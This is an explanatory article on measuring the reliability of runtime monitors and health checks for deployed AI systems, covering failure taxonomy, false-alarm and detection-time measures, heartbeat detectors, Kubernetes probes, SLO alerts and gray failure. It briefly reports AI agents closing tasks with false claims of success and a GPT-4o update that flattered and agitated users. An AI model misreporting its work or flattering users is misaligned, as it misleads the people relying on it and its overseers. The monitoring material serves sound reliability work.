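# Measuring the reliability of runtime monitors and health checks for deployed AI systems

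## Faults, monitors and alarms

Runtime monitoring means observing a computer system while people are using it, so that a person or another program learns of a failure soon enough to act. Operators of online services have long watched for crashed programs, slow replies and error codes. Operators of AI systems watch for these too, but they also face failures that show none of these signs, because a language model can return a wrong answer that is fluent and on time. A runtime monitor is the component that observes the system and outputs a score or an alarm about whether it has failed. Because a monitor can also be wrong, the people who depend on it need a way to describe how reliable it is. This requires a few terms, most of which are older than language models.

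### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the field that studies when people can justifiably trust a system's service, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which are synonyms in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error.

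Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an incident that illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. It involved a served language model, which runs on a company's machines and answers requests over a network. Such a model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it has just computed. The fault was a wrong configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August 2025 to some of the servers that run its Claude models. The error, which users could not see, was that these servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong in the context. A failure occurred when the model drew such a token, so that someone who had asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the answer. If the model drew an ordinary token instead,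 the error caused no failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the user.

A fault can also be dormant, meaning that it is present but causes no error, so a monitor that looks for failures cannot detect it. Anthropic found one in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug, which began causing errors when engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing that they had fixed the root cause. Even then it appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

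Failure is defined by what the system is for, so a service can meet its written specification and still fail its users. Failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", as Avižienis and colleagues put it. Failures of language models are even more so, because few operators can write down what a correct answer is.

The same taxonomy separates timing failures, where the service comes too early or too late, from content failures, where the information itself is wrong. Content failures are harder to monitor. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, describe one in a gateway, a program that forwards requests from an application to several model providers. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the history back. The second write erased the first. The model could no longer see the lost turns and its replies got worse, but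 the system returned HTTP 200, the web's code for success, on every request. The two engineers noticed only because a separate test of conversational consistency showed unexplained drops.

They conclude that the most severe failures of such gateways are "silent" ones, which pass every standard health check. The evidence is thin for so broad a claim, because their catalogue has five entries, of which two are silent, and they define "silent" partly as passing every standard health check. The lost turns are still easy to believe in. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter written for ordinary web services, already counts a 200 reply with the wrong content as an error, which only end-to-end tests can detect. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent" differently, for a failure in which no service arrives at all, which is about the easiest kind to notice.

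### The parts of a monitor

A monitor reads a signal, such as a status code, a response time, the text of a reply, or the probabilities behind that text. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) gives an example from an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps and calls software tools along the way. At every step, the agent emits a list of numbers, including a fingerprint built from three-character sequences, which can be computed without a second model or a network call.

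The monitor uses the signal to compute a score, which is normally higher for more suspicious cases. The score may be binary, such as whether a reply arrived, or fine-grained, such as the model's uncertainty over its most recent tokens. The alarm threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The operator chooses this threshold, and a lower one catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

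In the agent study, the researchers first tested the monitor on the same model they had used to calibrate it. Healthy runs stayed two orders of magnitude below the alarm threshold, and each kind of injected failure set off an alarm one step after it began. When they calibrated the monitor on Qwen 2.5 and used it on Llama 3.1, both small open models, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It also ranked failing runs against healthy ones about as well as chance, so a different threshold would have helped little. Recalibrating on Llama restored most of the performance.

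The alarm is the yes-or-no decision that comes out. When the monitor follows something that unfolds in steps, one crossing is usually enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) writes the risk of a false alarm for such a monitor as

P(s_t < λ at some step t | the sequence is safe),

where s_t is the score at step t and λ is the threshold. The score in that paper measures safety, so the alarm comes when it drops below λ, and raising λ produces more false alarms. Many other monitors score danger, and for them the direction is the reverse.

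The last step is the response, which is whatever people or programs do about the alarm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, surveyed monitors for the vision systems of cars, drones and robots, and found that most studies do not investigate what should happen after the monitor raises a basic flag. Handing control back to a human driver is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. In an online service, the usual response is to notify an engineer by a ticket, an email or a page that may wake them up. Google warns that engineers who get too many pages begin to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. The response therefore determines how much harm a false alarm does. Because the response also takes time, detection delay, the time from onset to detection, normally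 ends at the first alarm and excludes the repair.

### Passive monitors, health checks and tests before release

A passive monitor reads the live traffic between the system and its users without adding to it. A health check is a monitor that sends the system its own request and evaluates the reply, or the lack of one. In the simplest version, a program requests a page from a web server and checks for the status code 200. Google considers more than one or two such probes a minute unnecessarily frequent for a service with a 99.9% uptime target.

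The person who writes a health check chooses the questions, and can therefore know the right answers in advance. But the check covers only those questions, and only the path that its own requests happen to take. According to Anthropic, a routing bug that began on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of the requests for one Claude model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A single probe that took the same route as user traffic would have had about a 1 in 125 chance of reaching those servers, and would then have received a somewhat worse answer with no error message. A passive monitor can cover everything that users ask, but there are no known right answers to compare the responses with.

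Unlike both of these, tests before release examine a version that the public is not yet using. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into operation, needed because no test can cover every situation that a machine learning system will meet. Before the 2025 incidents, for example, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small "canary" groups first. It concedes that its evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting, in part because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

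The second example is a decline in the quality of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in the spring of 2026. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, lists three reasons why internal testing missed it: staff were using different builds from the public, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the evaluation suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Monitoring the live system would help with the first two problems but not, by itself, with the third, because a small drop is hard to distinguish from chance wherever it is measured.

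After the 2025 incidents, Anthropic announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. An evaluation that regularly sends prompts to the live service is a health check, and its owner needs to know its false-alarm and miss rates, as with any other health check.

### What a monitor can watch

Naveed and colleagues sort the things that people monitor into data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use. For measuring a monitor it is more useful to ask what single thing each alarm is about, since every rate needs a denominator. In a deployed AI system that can be:

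- A server process. It runs or it has crashed, and a monitor can wait for a regular "heartbeat" message and raise an alarm when the message fails to come.
- An inference service, meaning all the machinery that accepts requests and returns a model's replies. In Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a status notice of 23 November, the company reported such a failure across its Claude models. It shows in the share of requests that end in an error.
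- A single output. A monitor can follow a response token by token and look for phrases that keep repeating.
- An agent run. An agent may close a task with a confident report of success when it has not in fact done the job, so the monitor has to judge the whole run.
- Quality over a week or more. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code less wordy, which hurt the quality of its code in combination with other prompt changes, and took it out again on 20 April. No single reply would have proved the decline. The company had been investigating complaints since early March, and at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

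### The four outcomes of an alarm decision

A hypothetical assistant service gives 100,000 responses a day, of which 100 (0.1%) are faulty, meaning that the response itself is a failure. A monitor examines each response and either raises an alarm or does not, so every response falls into one of four cells. The counts below assume that the monitor raises an alarm on 80 of the faulty responses and on 1% of the healthy ones; both figures are invented.

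| | Faulty response | Healthy response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 (true positives) | 999 (false positives, or false alarms) | 1,079 |
| No alarm | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of failures on which the monitor raises an alarm: 80 / 100 = 80%. One minus it is the miss rate, here 20%.
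- The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases on which it raises an alarm: 999 / 99,900 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real failures: 80 / 1,079, or about 7.4%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures: 100 / 100,000 = 0.1%.

The detection rate and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column, and together they define the monitor's operating point at the chosen threshold. Precision is calculated from a row, which combines the two columns, so it depends on how common failures are. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is of little use here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% of the responses correctly. Ferreira and colleagues caution that accuracy misleads whenever one class is much larger than the other.

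The same table can be filled in from published figures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the tau2-bench benchmark to test a lightweight detector for agents that wrongly report success. When the detector flags the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, its recall is 72% and its precision is 50%. Half of the flagged runs, or 5% of all runs, are therefore real failures, and they make up 72% of all failures. The base rate of failure must then be about 7%, roughly seventy times that of the assistant service, so we should not expect the 50% precision to carry over to that service.

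### Three questions for a reliability claim

Anyone who calls a monitor reliable should be able to say how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, how many failures it misses, and how late its alarms are. The first is the false positive rate or, for a monitor that runs continuously, the mean time between false alarms. The second is the miss rate. The table does not show how late an alarm is, because an alarm that comes after the damage still counts as a true positive.

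A monitor can detect every failure without giving early warning of any. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares several ways of raising an alarm while a language model is still writing. With the model Apertus, a simple rule based on a token cap detected every failure with a false alarm rate of only 0.2%, but it gave no early warnings, and by the paper's measure its alarms came 3,276 tokens late. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, also detected every failure. It was early in 75% of cases, typically by 253 tokens, but its false alarm rate was 10.7%. If those rates held for the assistant service's 99,900 daily healthy responses, the token cap would cause about 200 false alarms a day and the probe nearly 10,700.

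## Measuring a monitor that watches a process

A process, meaning a single running program, is the simplest thing to monitor because it can fail unambiguously, by crashing and doing nothing more. Specialists in distributed computing, the study of programs that cooperate over a network, call a monitor for crashed processes a failure detector. They say the detector "suspects" a process when it raises an alarm about it and "trusts" the process otherwise, and they call a false alarm a "mistake".

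### Completeness and accuracy

In an asynchronous system, a message or a computing step can take arbitrarily long, so no amount of waiting can show whether a silent process has crashed or is only very slow. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, therefore allow a failure detector to make mistakes and to later withdraw a suspicion that a process has crashed.

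A failure detector can be described by its completeness and accuracy. Completeness limits the failures it can miss. Strong completeness requires that every working process eventually suspect every crashed process, and continue to suspect it permanently. Accuracy limits false alarms, and strong accuracy requires that the detector never suspect a process before it crashes.

Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A detector that permanently suspects every process satisfies strong completeness, but Chandra and Toueg call it useless because it provides no information about failures. In the terms of the outcome table, its detection rate and false positive rate are both 100%. A detector that never suspects anything satisfies strong accuracy, but both its rates are 0% and it is just as useless.

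Many practical systems cannot achieve strong accuracy, so Chandra and Toueg also define weaker versions. The weakest requires only that, after some unknown time, at least one working process is never suspected. A detector that waits for regular heartbeat messages can often achieve this by lengthening its timeouts. If a heartbeat arrives after the detector has suspected its sender, the detector withdraws the suspicion and waits longer next time.

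Even this weak guarantee is enough for consensus, in which several processes must agree on one value although some may crash, provided that a majority keep working. The algorithm is designed so that a false alarm can delay a decision but cannot make processes choose different values. If the detector fails to keep the guarantee, the processes may never decide.

The weakness of these definitions is the word "eventually". *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) points out that a detector can satisfy them even if it first suspects a process an hour after the process crashes. Such a detector would be useless to an application that has to reach agreement many times a minute.

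### Detection time, mistakes and their duration

Chen and colleagues replace "eventually" with quantities that an engineer can measure. In their model, one process sends messages to another over a link that may delay or lose them, and the detector at the receiving end outputs either "trust" or "suspect" at every moment. They define:

- Detection time: the time from the crash until the detector starts to suspect the process permanently.
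- Mistake recurrence time: the time from the start of one mistake to the start of the next. A mistake starts whenever the output changes from "trust" to "suspect" while the process is running. The average of this quantity is the mean time between false alarms.
- Mistake duration: the time from the start of a mistake until the detector trusts the process again.
- Query accuracy probability: the probability that the output is correct at a random moment while the process is running.

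To estimate detection time, an engineer has to crash the process repeatedly, but the other three measures can be estimated from long runs in which the process does not crash.

Chen and colleagues use two imaginary detectors to show why the query accuracy probability is not enough. One alternates between trusting a healthy process for 12 units of time and suspecting it for 4. The other trusts it for 3 units and suspects it for 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the first makes a mistake every 16 units and the second makes one every 4. If each mistake causes a serious disruption, such as removing a working server from a cluster, the second detector is much worse. But it might suit an application that only has to wait until the mistake is over, because each wait is shorter.

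The mistake rate is not enough either. A detector that trusts for 8 units and suspects for 8 makes exactly as many mistakes as the one that trusts for 12 and suspects for 4, but it is right only half of the time. The quantities are related by

query accuracy probability = 1 − (average mistake duration / average mistake recurrence time).

An engineer can compute a monitor's accuracy from the average recurrence time and average duration of its false alarms, but cannot recover those averages from the accuracy. A monitor that is right 99.9% of the time on a healthy system might raise one 86-second false alarm a day, or 86 false alarms of one second each. Chen and colleagues therefore treat recurrence time and duration as the primary measures of accuracy.

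An average recurrence time is of little use for predicting how a particular job will fare unless the spread is reported with it. Suppose that the stretches between mistakes last 12 hours on average, and that someone starts a job at a random moment. If all the stretches are equally long, the expected time until the next mistake is 6 hours. If they alternate between 1 hour and 23 hours, the job will nearly always start in a long one, and the formula in the paper gives an expected time of about 11 hours.

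### A heartbeat algorithm with a bounded delay

The usual heartbeat monitor starts a timer when a heartbeat arrives and marks the process as suspected if the timer runs out before the next heartbeat arrives. Chen and colleagues identify two defects in this method, both caused by starting the timer on arrival.

The first defect is that a heartbeat that arrives quickly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the process sends a heartbeat every second and the timer runs for 1.5 seconds. If one heartbeat arrives instantly and the next takes 0.6 seconds, the timer runs out 0.1 seconds before the second arrives. If both had taken 0.6 seconds, there would have been no alarm. The second defect is that a delayed heartbeat can postpone the detection of a crash. If the process crashes just after sending a heartbeat that the network delays for 20 seconds, the monitor starts its timer only when that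 heartbeat arrives, so it detects the crash after 21.5 seconds. The worst-case detection time is the longest possible message delay plus the timeout, and in many systems the longest delay is orders of magnitude above the average.

Their own algorithm ties the deadlines to the times at which the process sends its heartbeats. It has two parameters, the heartbeat interval η and a time shift δ, and the basic version assumes that the two machines have synchronized clocks. It works as follows:

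1. The monitored process sends heartbeat number i at time i × η.
2. The monitor sets a deadline for that heartbeat at i × η + δ.
3. At the deadline, the monitor checks whether it has received heartbeat i or any later one. If it has, it trusts the process until the next deadline.
4. If it has not, it suspects the process, and continues to do so until heartbeat i or a later one arrives.

The bound on detection time follows in a few lines. Suppose that the process crashes at some moment after sending heartbeat i and before it would have sent heartbeat i + 1. No heartbeat numbered i + 1 or higher will ever exist, so from the deadline for heartbeat i + 1 onwards the monitor suspects the process permanently. That deadline is at (i + 1) × η + δ. The crash came no earlier than i × η, when the process sent its last heartbeat. The difference is at most η + δ, hence

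detection time ≤ η + δ.

Lost or delayed messages cannot break the bound on detection time, because after a crash the monitor is waiting for a heartbeat that the process never sent. Chen and colleagues also prove that no other detector with the same heartbeat interval and detection-time bound has a higher query accuracy probability. In the journal version, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2002) report simulations in which the algorithm outperforms the usual timer.

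### What a longer wait buys

Take a process that sends a heartbeat every second over a network that loses 1% of messages, independently of one another, and delivers the rest within a few milliseconds. With a shift of 2 seconds, the monitor detects any crash within 3 seconds. How often does it make a mistake? The formula in the paper is

average mistake recurrence time = η / (q × u).

Here u is the probability that, at a given deadline, neither the expected heartbeat nor any later one has arrived. The factor q is the probability that the heartbeat before the expected one arrived in time. Without q, the formula would count a mistake already under way as a new one.

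The process sends heartbeat i two seconds before its deadline, the next heartbeat one second before, and the one after that at the deadline itself. The monitor therefore makes a mistake if the network loses the first two, so u = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With q = 0.99, the average recurrence time is 1 / (0.99 × 0.0001) = 10,101 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. With a shift of 3 seconds, the network has to lose three in a row. The longer shift multiplies the recurrence time by 100, to 1,010,101 seconds or about 11.7 days, and raises the bound on detection time to 4 seconds.

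The paper's formula for mistake duration shows that there is a better choice than either:

| Shift | Detection time at most | Average time between mistakes | Average mistake duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 s | 2.8 hours | about 0.01 s |
| 2.1 s | 3.1 s | 11.7 days | about 0.9 s |
| 3 s | 4 s | 11.7 days | about 0.01 s |

Nearly all the mistakes with the 2-second shift end within milliseconds, because a third heartbeat is already on its way when the deadline passes. Waiting another tenth of a second gives it time to arrive. Chen and colleagues get a similar setting in their own example, which requires detection within 30 seconds, at most one mistake a month on average, and an average mistake lasting no more than a minute. For 1% loss and an average delay of 0.02 seconds, their procedure gives an interval of 9.97 seconds and a shift of 20.03 seconds. The shift is just over twice the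 interval, which leaves a third heartbeat 0.09 seconds to arrive.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that losses are independent, but networks often lose messages in bursts. If the overall loss rate stayed at 1% but half of all losses were followed by another loss, the monitor with the 2-second shift would make a mistake about every 400 seconds instead of every 2.8 hours. The bound on detection time would not change. Chen and colleagues note that independence holds in practice only if the heartbeats are far enough apart, so an engineer should estimate the false alarm rate from a long run on the real network as well as from the formula.

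Conditions on that network may also change between working hours and the night. For this case the paper gives a more cautious way to choose the parameters, which needs only the loss rate and the mean and variance of the heartbeat delay. The monitor can keep estimating all three from recent heartbeats and adjust its parameters to match. Waiting longer before reporting a failure reduces false alarms especially well here because a crash stops the heartbeats altogether, whereas a gradual decline leaves a weaker signal and needs a different analysis.

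### Processes that crash and come back

Chen and colleagues assume that a crash is permanent and treat a restarted process as a new one. Under that assumption, their detector never misses a crash, so detection time is the only measure needed for real failures. However, most servers today restart automatically, and a process can be running again before the monitor detects the crash.

*On the quality of service of crash-recovery failure detectors* (Ma, Hillston and Anderson, 2007) extends the measures to processes that can crash and recover. It adds the detection rate (the proportion of failures detected) and how quickly the detector recognizes a recovery. Both depend on the monitored process as well as on the monitor. In the paper's simulations, the process's average time to failure and average time to recovery could have a significant effect on how well the detector performed.

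Suppose that in the worked example the restarted process returns to the same numbered schedule of heartbeats and the network loses none of them. With the 2-second shift, the monitor suspects a process that has missed two heartbeats in a row, so it never detects an outage shorter than 1 second and always detects one longer than 2 seconds. An outage of 1.5 seconds contains either one or two scheduled heartbeats, and the monitor detects half of these outages. Lengthening the shift to 2.1 seconds removed 99% of the mistakes, but the monitor then needs three missing heartbeats and misses every outage shorter than 2 seconds.

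Whether missing a short outage matters depends on what the process loses. A web server that is down for a second may lose a few requests, which users' browsers can send again. A process holding hours of unsaved work loses that work when it crashes, even if it restarts within half a second. A crash detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of outage lengths.

### Liveness and readiness probes

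Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of machines, applies these ideas as health checks. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with what it needs, and an agent on every machine regularly probes the containers there. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* distinguishes probes by the response to a failure. If a container fails its liveness probe, the agent restarts it. If it fails its readiness probe, it keeps running but receives no user traffic until it passes again.

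Three settings determine how fast and how accurate a probe is. The period is the time between probes, 10 seconds by default. The timeout is how long the agent waits for a reply, 1 second by default. The failure threshold is the number of consecutive failures that count as a failed check, 3 by default. With these defaults, the agent takes between 21 and 31 seconds to detect a program that hangs. If the program hangs immediately after passing a probe, the next three probes go out 10, 20 and 30 seconds later, and the third times out at 31 seconds. If it hangs just before a probe, the delay is 21 seconds.

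The Kubernetes tutorial *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* contains, in effect, a small fault injection experiment, which causes a failure deliberately to see whether the monitor reports it. The container creates a file when it starts and deletes it after 30 seconds. A probe looks for the file every 5 seconds, and three failures in a row trigger a restart, so Kubernetes should kill the container 10 to 15 seconds after the file is deleted. In the sample output, it kills the container about 43 seconds after the start, or 13 seconds after the deletion.

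The failure threshold reduces false alarms in the same way as the shift in the heartbeat algorithm. If a healthy container failed 1% of its probes independently, it would fail three in a row about every 117 days. An operator with 1,000 containers would still see a needless restart about every 2.8 hours. In practice the failures are not independent, because a surge of requests slows down many containers at once. According to the Kubernetes documentation, badly configured liveness probes can then cause cascading failures. The agent restarts overloaded containers, and the remaining ones take over their work and begin to fail their probes too.

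A readiness probe does less harm when it is wrong, because the container stays up and can return to service. The Kubernetes documentation describes a common pattern in which both probes send the same lightweight request, but the liveness probe has a higher failure threshold. The container first stops receiving traffic, and the agent restarts it only if the problem continues. A program that has to load a large amount of data, such as a language model server, may also need a startup probe, which delays the liveness probe until the program has started. A startup probe that runs every 10 seconds with a failure threshold of 30 gives the program five minutes to start.

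Automatic restarts also make the monitor harder to evaluate. Chandra and Toueg mention an older system, Isis, that forced a process to crash if the detector wrongly suspected it, so the detector always appeared correct to the applications. A liveness probe has a similar effect, because a restart is counted the same way whether the program was stuck or merely slow. The number of restarts is therefore not the number of failures, and to measure the probe's precision, an operator has to examine what the containers were doing when the agent killed them.

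The faults a probe can detect also depend on what it checks. An HTTP probe passes if the reply has a status code from 200 to 399, whatever its content. A probe that only opens a network connection passes even if the program closes the connection immediately. If a container has no probe of a given kind, Kubernetes counts that check as passed.

### Alerts about a whole service

Losing one of a service's many processes may not affect users, and a service may fail its users even when every process is running. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in a workbook for the engineers who keep services running, therefore bases alerts on the share of requests that fail. It starts from a service level objective (SLO), for example that 99.9% of requests over 30 days should succeed. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, and an event is worth an alert if it uses up a large part of that budget.

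The chapter's four measures of an alerting rule are precision, recall, detection time and reset time. Precision is the share of detected events that were significant, and recall is the share of significant events that were detected. Reset time is how long the alert continues after the problem is over. It corresponds to the speed of detecting a recovery in Ma and colleagues' work.

None of the heartbeat measures corresponds to precision, because precision depends on the base rate of crashes. If the process in the worked example crashed once a month, the monitor with the 2-second shift would raise about 257 false alarms for every real one, a precision of 0.4%. A 2.1-second shift would reduce that to 2.6 false alarms for every real one, a precision of 28%.

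Google compares several rules for the 99.9% objective. Improving a rule on one property tends to make it worse on another. The detection times in the table are for a total outage. Google gives most of the figures, and the rest follow from the length of the averaging window.

| Alert when the error rate is | Detection time | Reset time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.1% over 10 minutes | 0.6 s | about 10 min | up to 144 alerts a day while the service meets its objective |
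| above 0.1% over 36 hours | 2 min 10 s | 36 hours | the alert continues long after the repair |
| above 0.1% without interruption for an hour | 1 hour | about 1 min | a total outage uses 140% of the budget before the alert |
| above 3.6% over 1 hour | 2 min 10 s | 58 min | a steady 3.5% uses the whole budget in 20.5 hours without an alert |
| above 1.44% over both 1 hour and 5 minutes | 52 s | 5 min | lower error rates need additional, slower rules |

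The third rule resembles the failure threshold of a Kubernetes probe because both require the problem to persist. Google advises against it for error rates because even a momentary recovery restarts the timer. In its example, a service fails completely for 5 minutes in every 10. A rule that requires 10 uninterrupted minutes of failure never raises an alert, although each outage uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget.

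The last rule is the core of Google's recommendation. The one-hour window limits alerts to problems large enough to matter, and the five-minute window ends the alert soon after the errors stop. Google adds a similar pair of windows for errors that use the budget more slowly, and sends a ticket instead of a page when the errors would take days to exhaust the budget.

All of these rules need enough traffic. With 10 requests an hour, one failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly budget, so the rules would page an engineer for what may be a chance event. Google suggests adding artificial requests, but warns that they can hide failures that affect only real users. If an operator adds 990 artificial requests an hour, and these all succeed while all 10 real ones fail, the overall error rate is 1%, below the one-hour rule's threshold of 1.44%. Google's six-hour rule, with its 0.6% threshold, would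 take more than three and a half hours to raise an alert.

### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a class of failures in which users have problems while the monitor reports that the system is healthy. The simplest example is a server whose request-handling part is stuck, so users get no answer, while the part that sends heartbeats still works. By the measures of Chen and colleagues, the detector is flawless here, because the process has not crashed and "trust" is the correct output.

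The definition compares two observers, the system's own monitor and the applications that use the system. Gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the monitor finds it healthy. If both detect a problem, it is an ordinary failure and repair can begin. If only the monitor detects a problem, it may have found a fault early or raised a false alarm.

This scheme is easier to apply to a live service than the table of four outcomes because it does not require knowing the system's true state. But errors in the applications can make its results wrong. Taken literally, the scheme would classify a healthy system as being in gray failure if a single badly written application wrongly reported a problem.

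The cases come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and in several of them the health check took a different path from the users' traffic. For example, a faulty driver caused severe network problems for some virtual machines. The software responsible for detecting failures received their heartbeats through an agent on the same physical machine, so the heartbeats did not depend on the broken connection. It continued to classify the virtual machines as healthy until a user complained. In one incident, its records showed uninterrupted good health except for reboots that the user had started.

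Spare equipment can make matters worse. If a network switch crashes, the network sends the traffic through other switches. If it only drops some packets at random, the traffic usually keeps its route. Huang and colleagues consider a request that a front-end server passes on to m other servers, almost all of which have to reply. With n central switches, the probability that the request crosses one particular switch is

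1 − ((n − 1) / n)^m.

With 4 switches and 20 servers, this is 99.7%, so a single faulty switch can delay nearly every request. Adding switches helps against crashes, but it also increases the chance that at least one is dropping packets.

Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on experience and give no counts. Seven years later, Li and Huang (2024), in a talk also titled *Gray Failure*, still attributed the major breakdowns in cloud services to it. The talk doesn't independently confirm the claim, since the speakers come from Azure and from the original research, but the mechanism is clear enough in the individual cases.

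As a remedy, they propose measuring several signs of health instead of a single heartbeat, and sending probes that imitate what applications do. In the case of the virtual machines, counters inside each machine showed network traffic dropping soon after the problem began. But no set of probes can reproduce every application, and frequent probing adds load to a system that may already be struggling. They also suggest combining reports from many components, each of which observes only part of the system. Huang has presented a tool for this, Panorama, which analyses a system's code to turn its components into observers.

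Gray failure also makes detection delay depend on which event it is measured from. Huang and colleagues describe a typical course in which a minor fault grows until users notice it, and the monitor detects it only later, when the system goes down. In an Azure storage incident, some servers were running out of capacity, but a bug kept the storage manager from detecting this, so it kept sending them data. They crashed, restarted and crashed again, and as the system withdrew them from service, the extra load brought down others. The machines that used the storage had recorded a rise in errors well before the storage service detected the problem. The detection delay in such a case is close to zero if measured from the complete failure, but if measured from the first rise in errors, it covers the whole period in which engineers could still have prevented the collapse.

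## What counts as a failure when a model is watched

For crashed processes, detection time can be measured only if there is a moment at which the process crashed, and the mean time between false alarms only if there are periods when it was certainly running. Applying these measures to a language model assumes that the model also has a moment of failure and periods when it is certainly working.

The case for doing so is that a model's monitor, like a failure detector, switches between trust and suspicion over time, and the formulas do not depend on what the monitor watches. They carry over if five premises hold:

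1. At any moment, the model either has failed or has not.
2. Every failure has an onset.
3. A failure lasts until someone repairs it.
4. Healthy behaviour is stable, so a false positive rate measured last month still applies.
5. The model does not respond to being watched.

The premises do not always hold for ordinary processes either. Servers can restart themselves, and a probe adds load to the machine it checks. With models, the exceptions are common enough to change what the numbers mean, but an evaluator can usually still get a usable measure by counting something else.

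*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery, the average time from a breakdown to restored service, to groups of AI agents that work together. As Or notes, the classical measure assumes that a system is either up or down, whereas a group of agents can keep running while its reasoning drifts. The adapted formula still needs two timestamps per fault, one for the fault and one for the return to coherent reasoning. The experiment could supply both because its faults were simulated, but in a live system somebody has to decide when the fault occurred and when coherent reasoning returned.

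### One wrong answer in 20

Suppose someone sends a model the same prompt 20 times and gets 19 right answers and one wrong one. Because the model draws its tokens at random, this can happen without any change to the model. If a wrong answer meant that the model had failed, it would have failed and recovered between requests while staying exactly the same.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. They found that agents, too, could succeed at a task once and fail on the next attempt with the same model. They examined three causes: chance during execution, ambiguous instructions, and variation in how the agent approaches the task. Ambiguous instructions make failures harder to count, because two runs that follow different readings of an instruction may both be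 acceptable.

The solution is to use "failed" and "healthy" for outputs, and to describe the model by its failure rate on a stated kind of prompt. An operator who needs a yes-or-no state for the model can set a maximum failure rate and treat the model as failed while its rate is above that limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the test runs, which stops the tester from choosing a limit to suit the results.

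Estimating a failure rate takes many samples. If a model gives one wrong answer in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 0.1% to 25%. A model that fails on 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of answering all 20 correctly, and an evaluator would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails on repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent by this definition, so outcome consistency cannot replace the failure rate.

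A tolerance is also unsuitable when a single wrong answer can do serious harm, such as a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine. The operator then wants an alarm for each wrong answer, whatever the error rate.

### When a failure begins and ends

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable", or sycophantic. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

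According to the longer account, OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

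Even with these dates, the failure has no single start or end. It began on Thursday for the first users and on Friday for the last, so the delay until Sunday was two or three days. It can be counted as ending with either the new system prompt or the completed rollback, so it lasted between two and five days.

Before measuring detection delay, an evaluator can define when the failure begins and what counts as detecting it. If several moments could count as the onset, the evaluator can report the delay from each. When quality declines and no deployment marks the start, the evaluator can set the onset at the moment the failure rate rises above the tolerance and stays there for a stated time.

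Most importantly, the clock for recovery time should not start at detection. In one definition, Or sets the first timestamp at the moment the fault is detected, although the paper elsewhere includes detection time in the total. Under that definition, a failure that goes unnoticed for 60 days and is then repaired in an hour has a recovery time of one hour. A failure that nobody ever notices is left out of the average.

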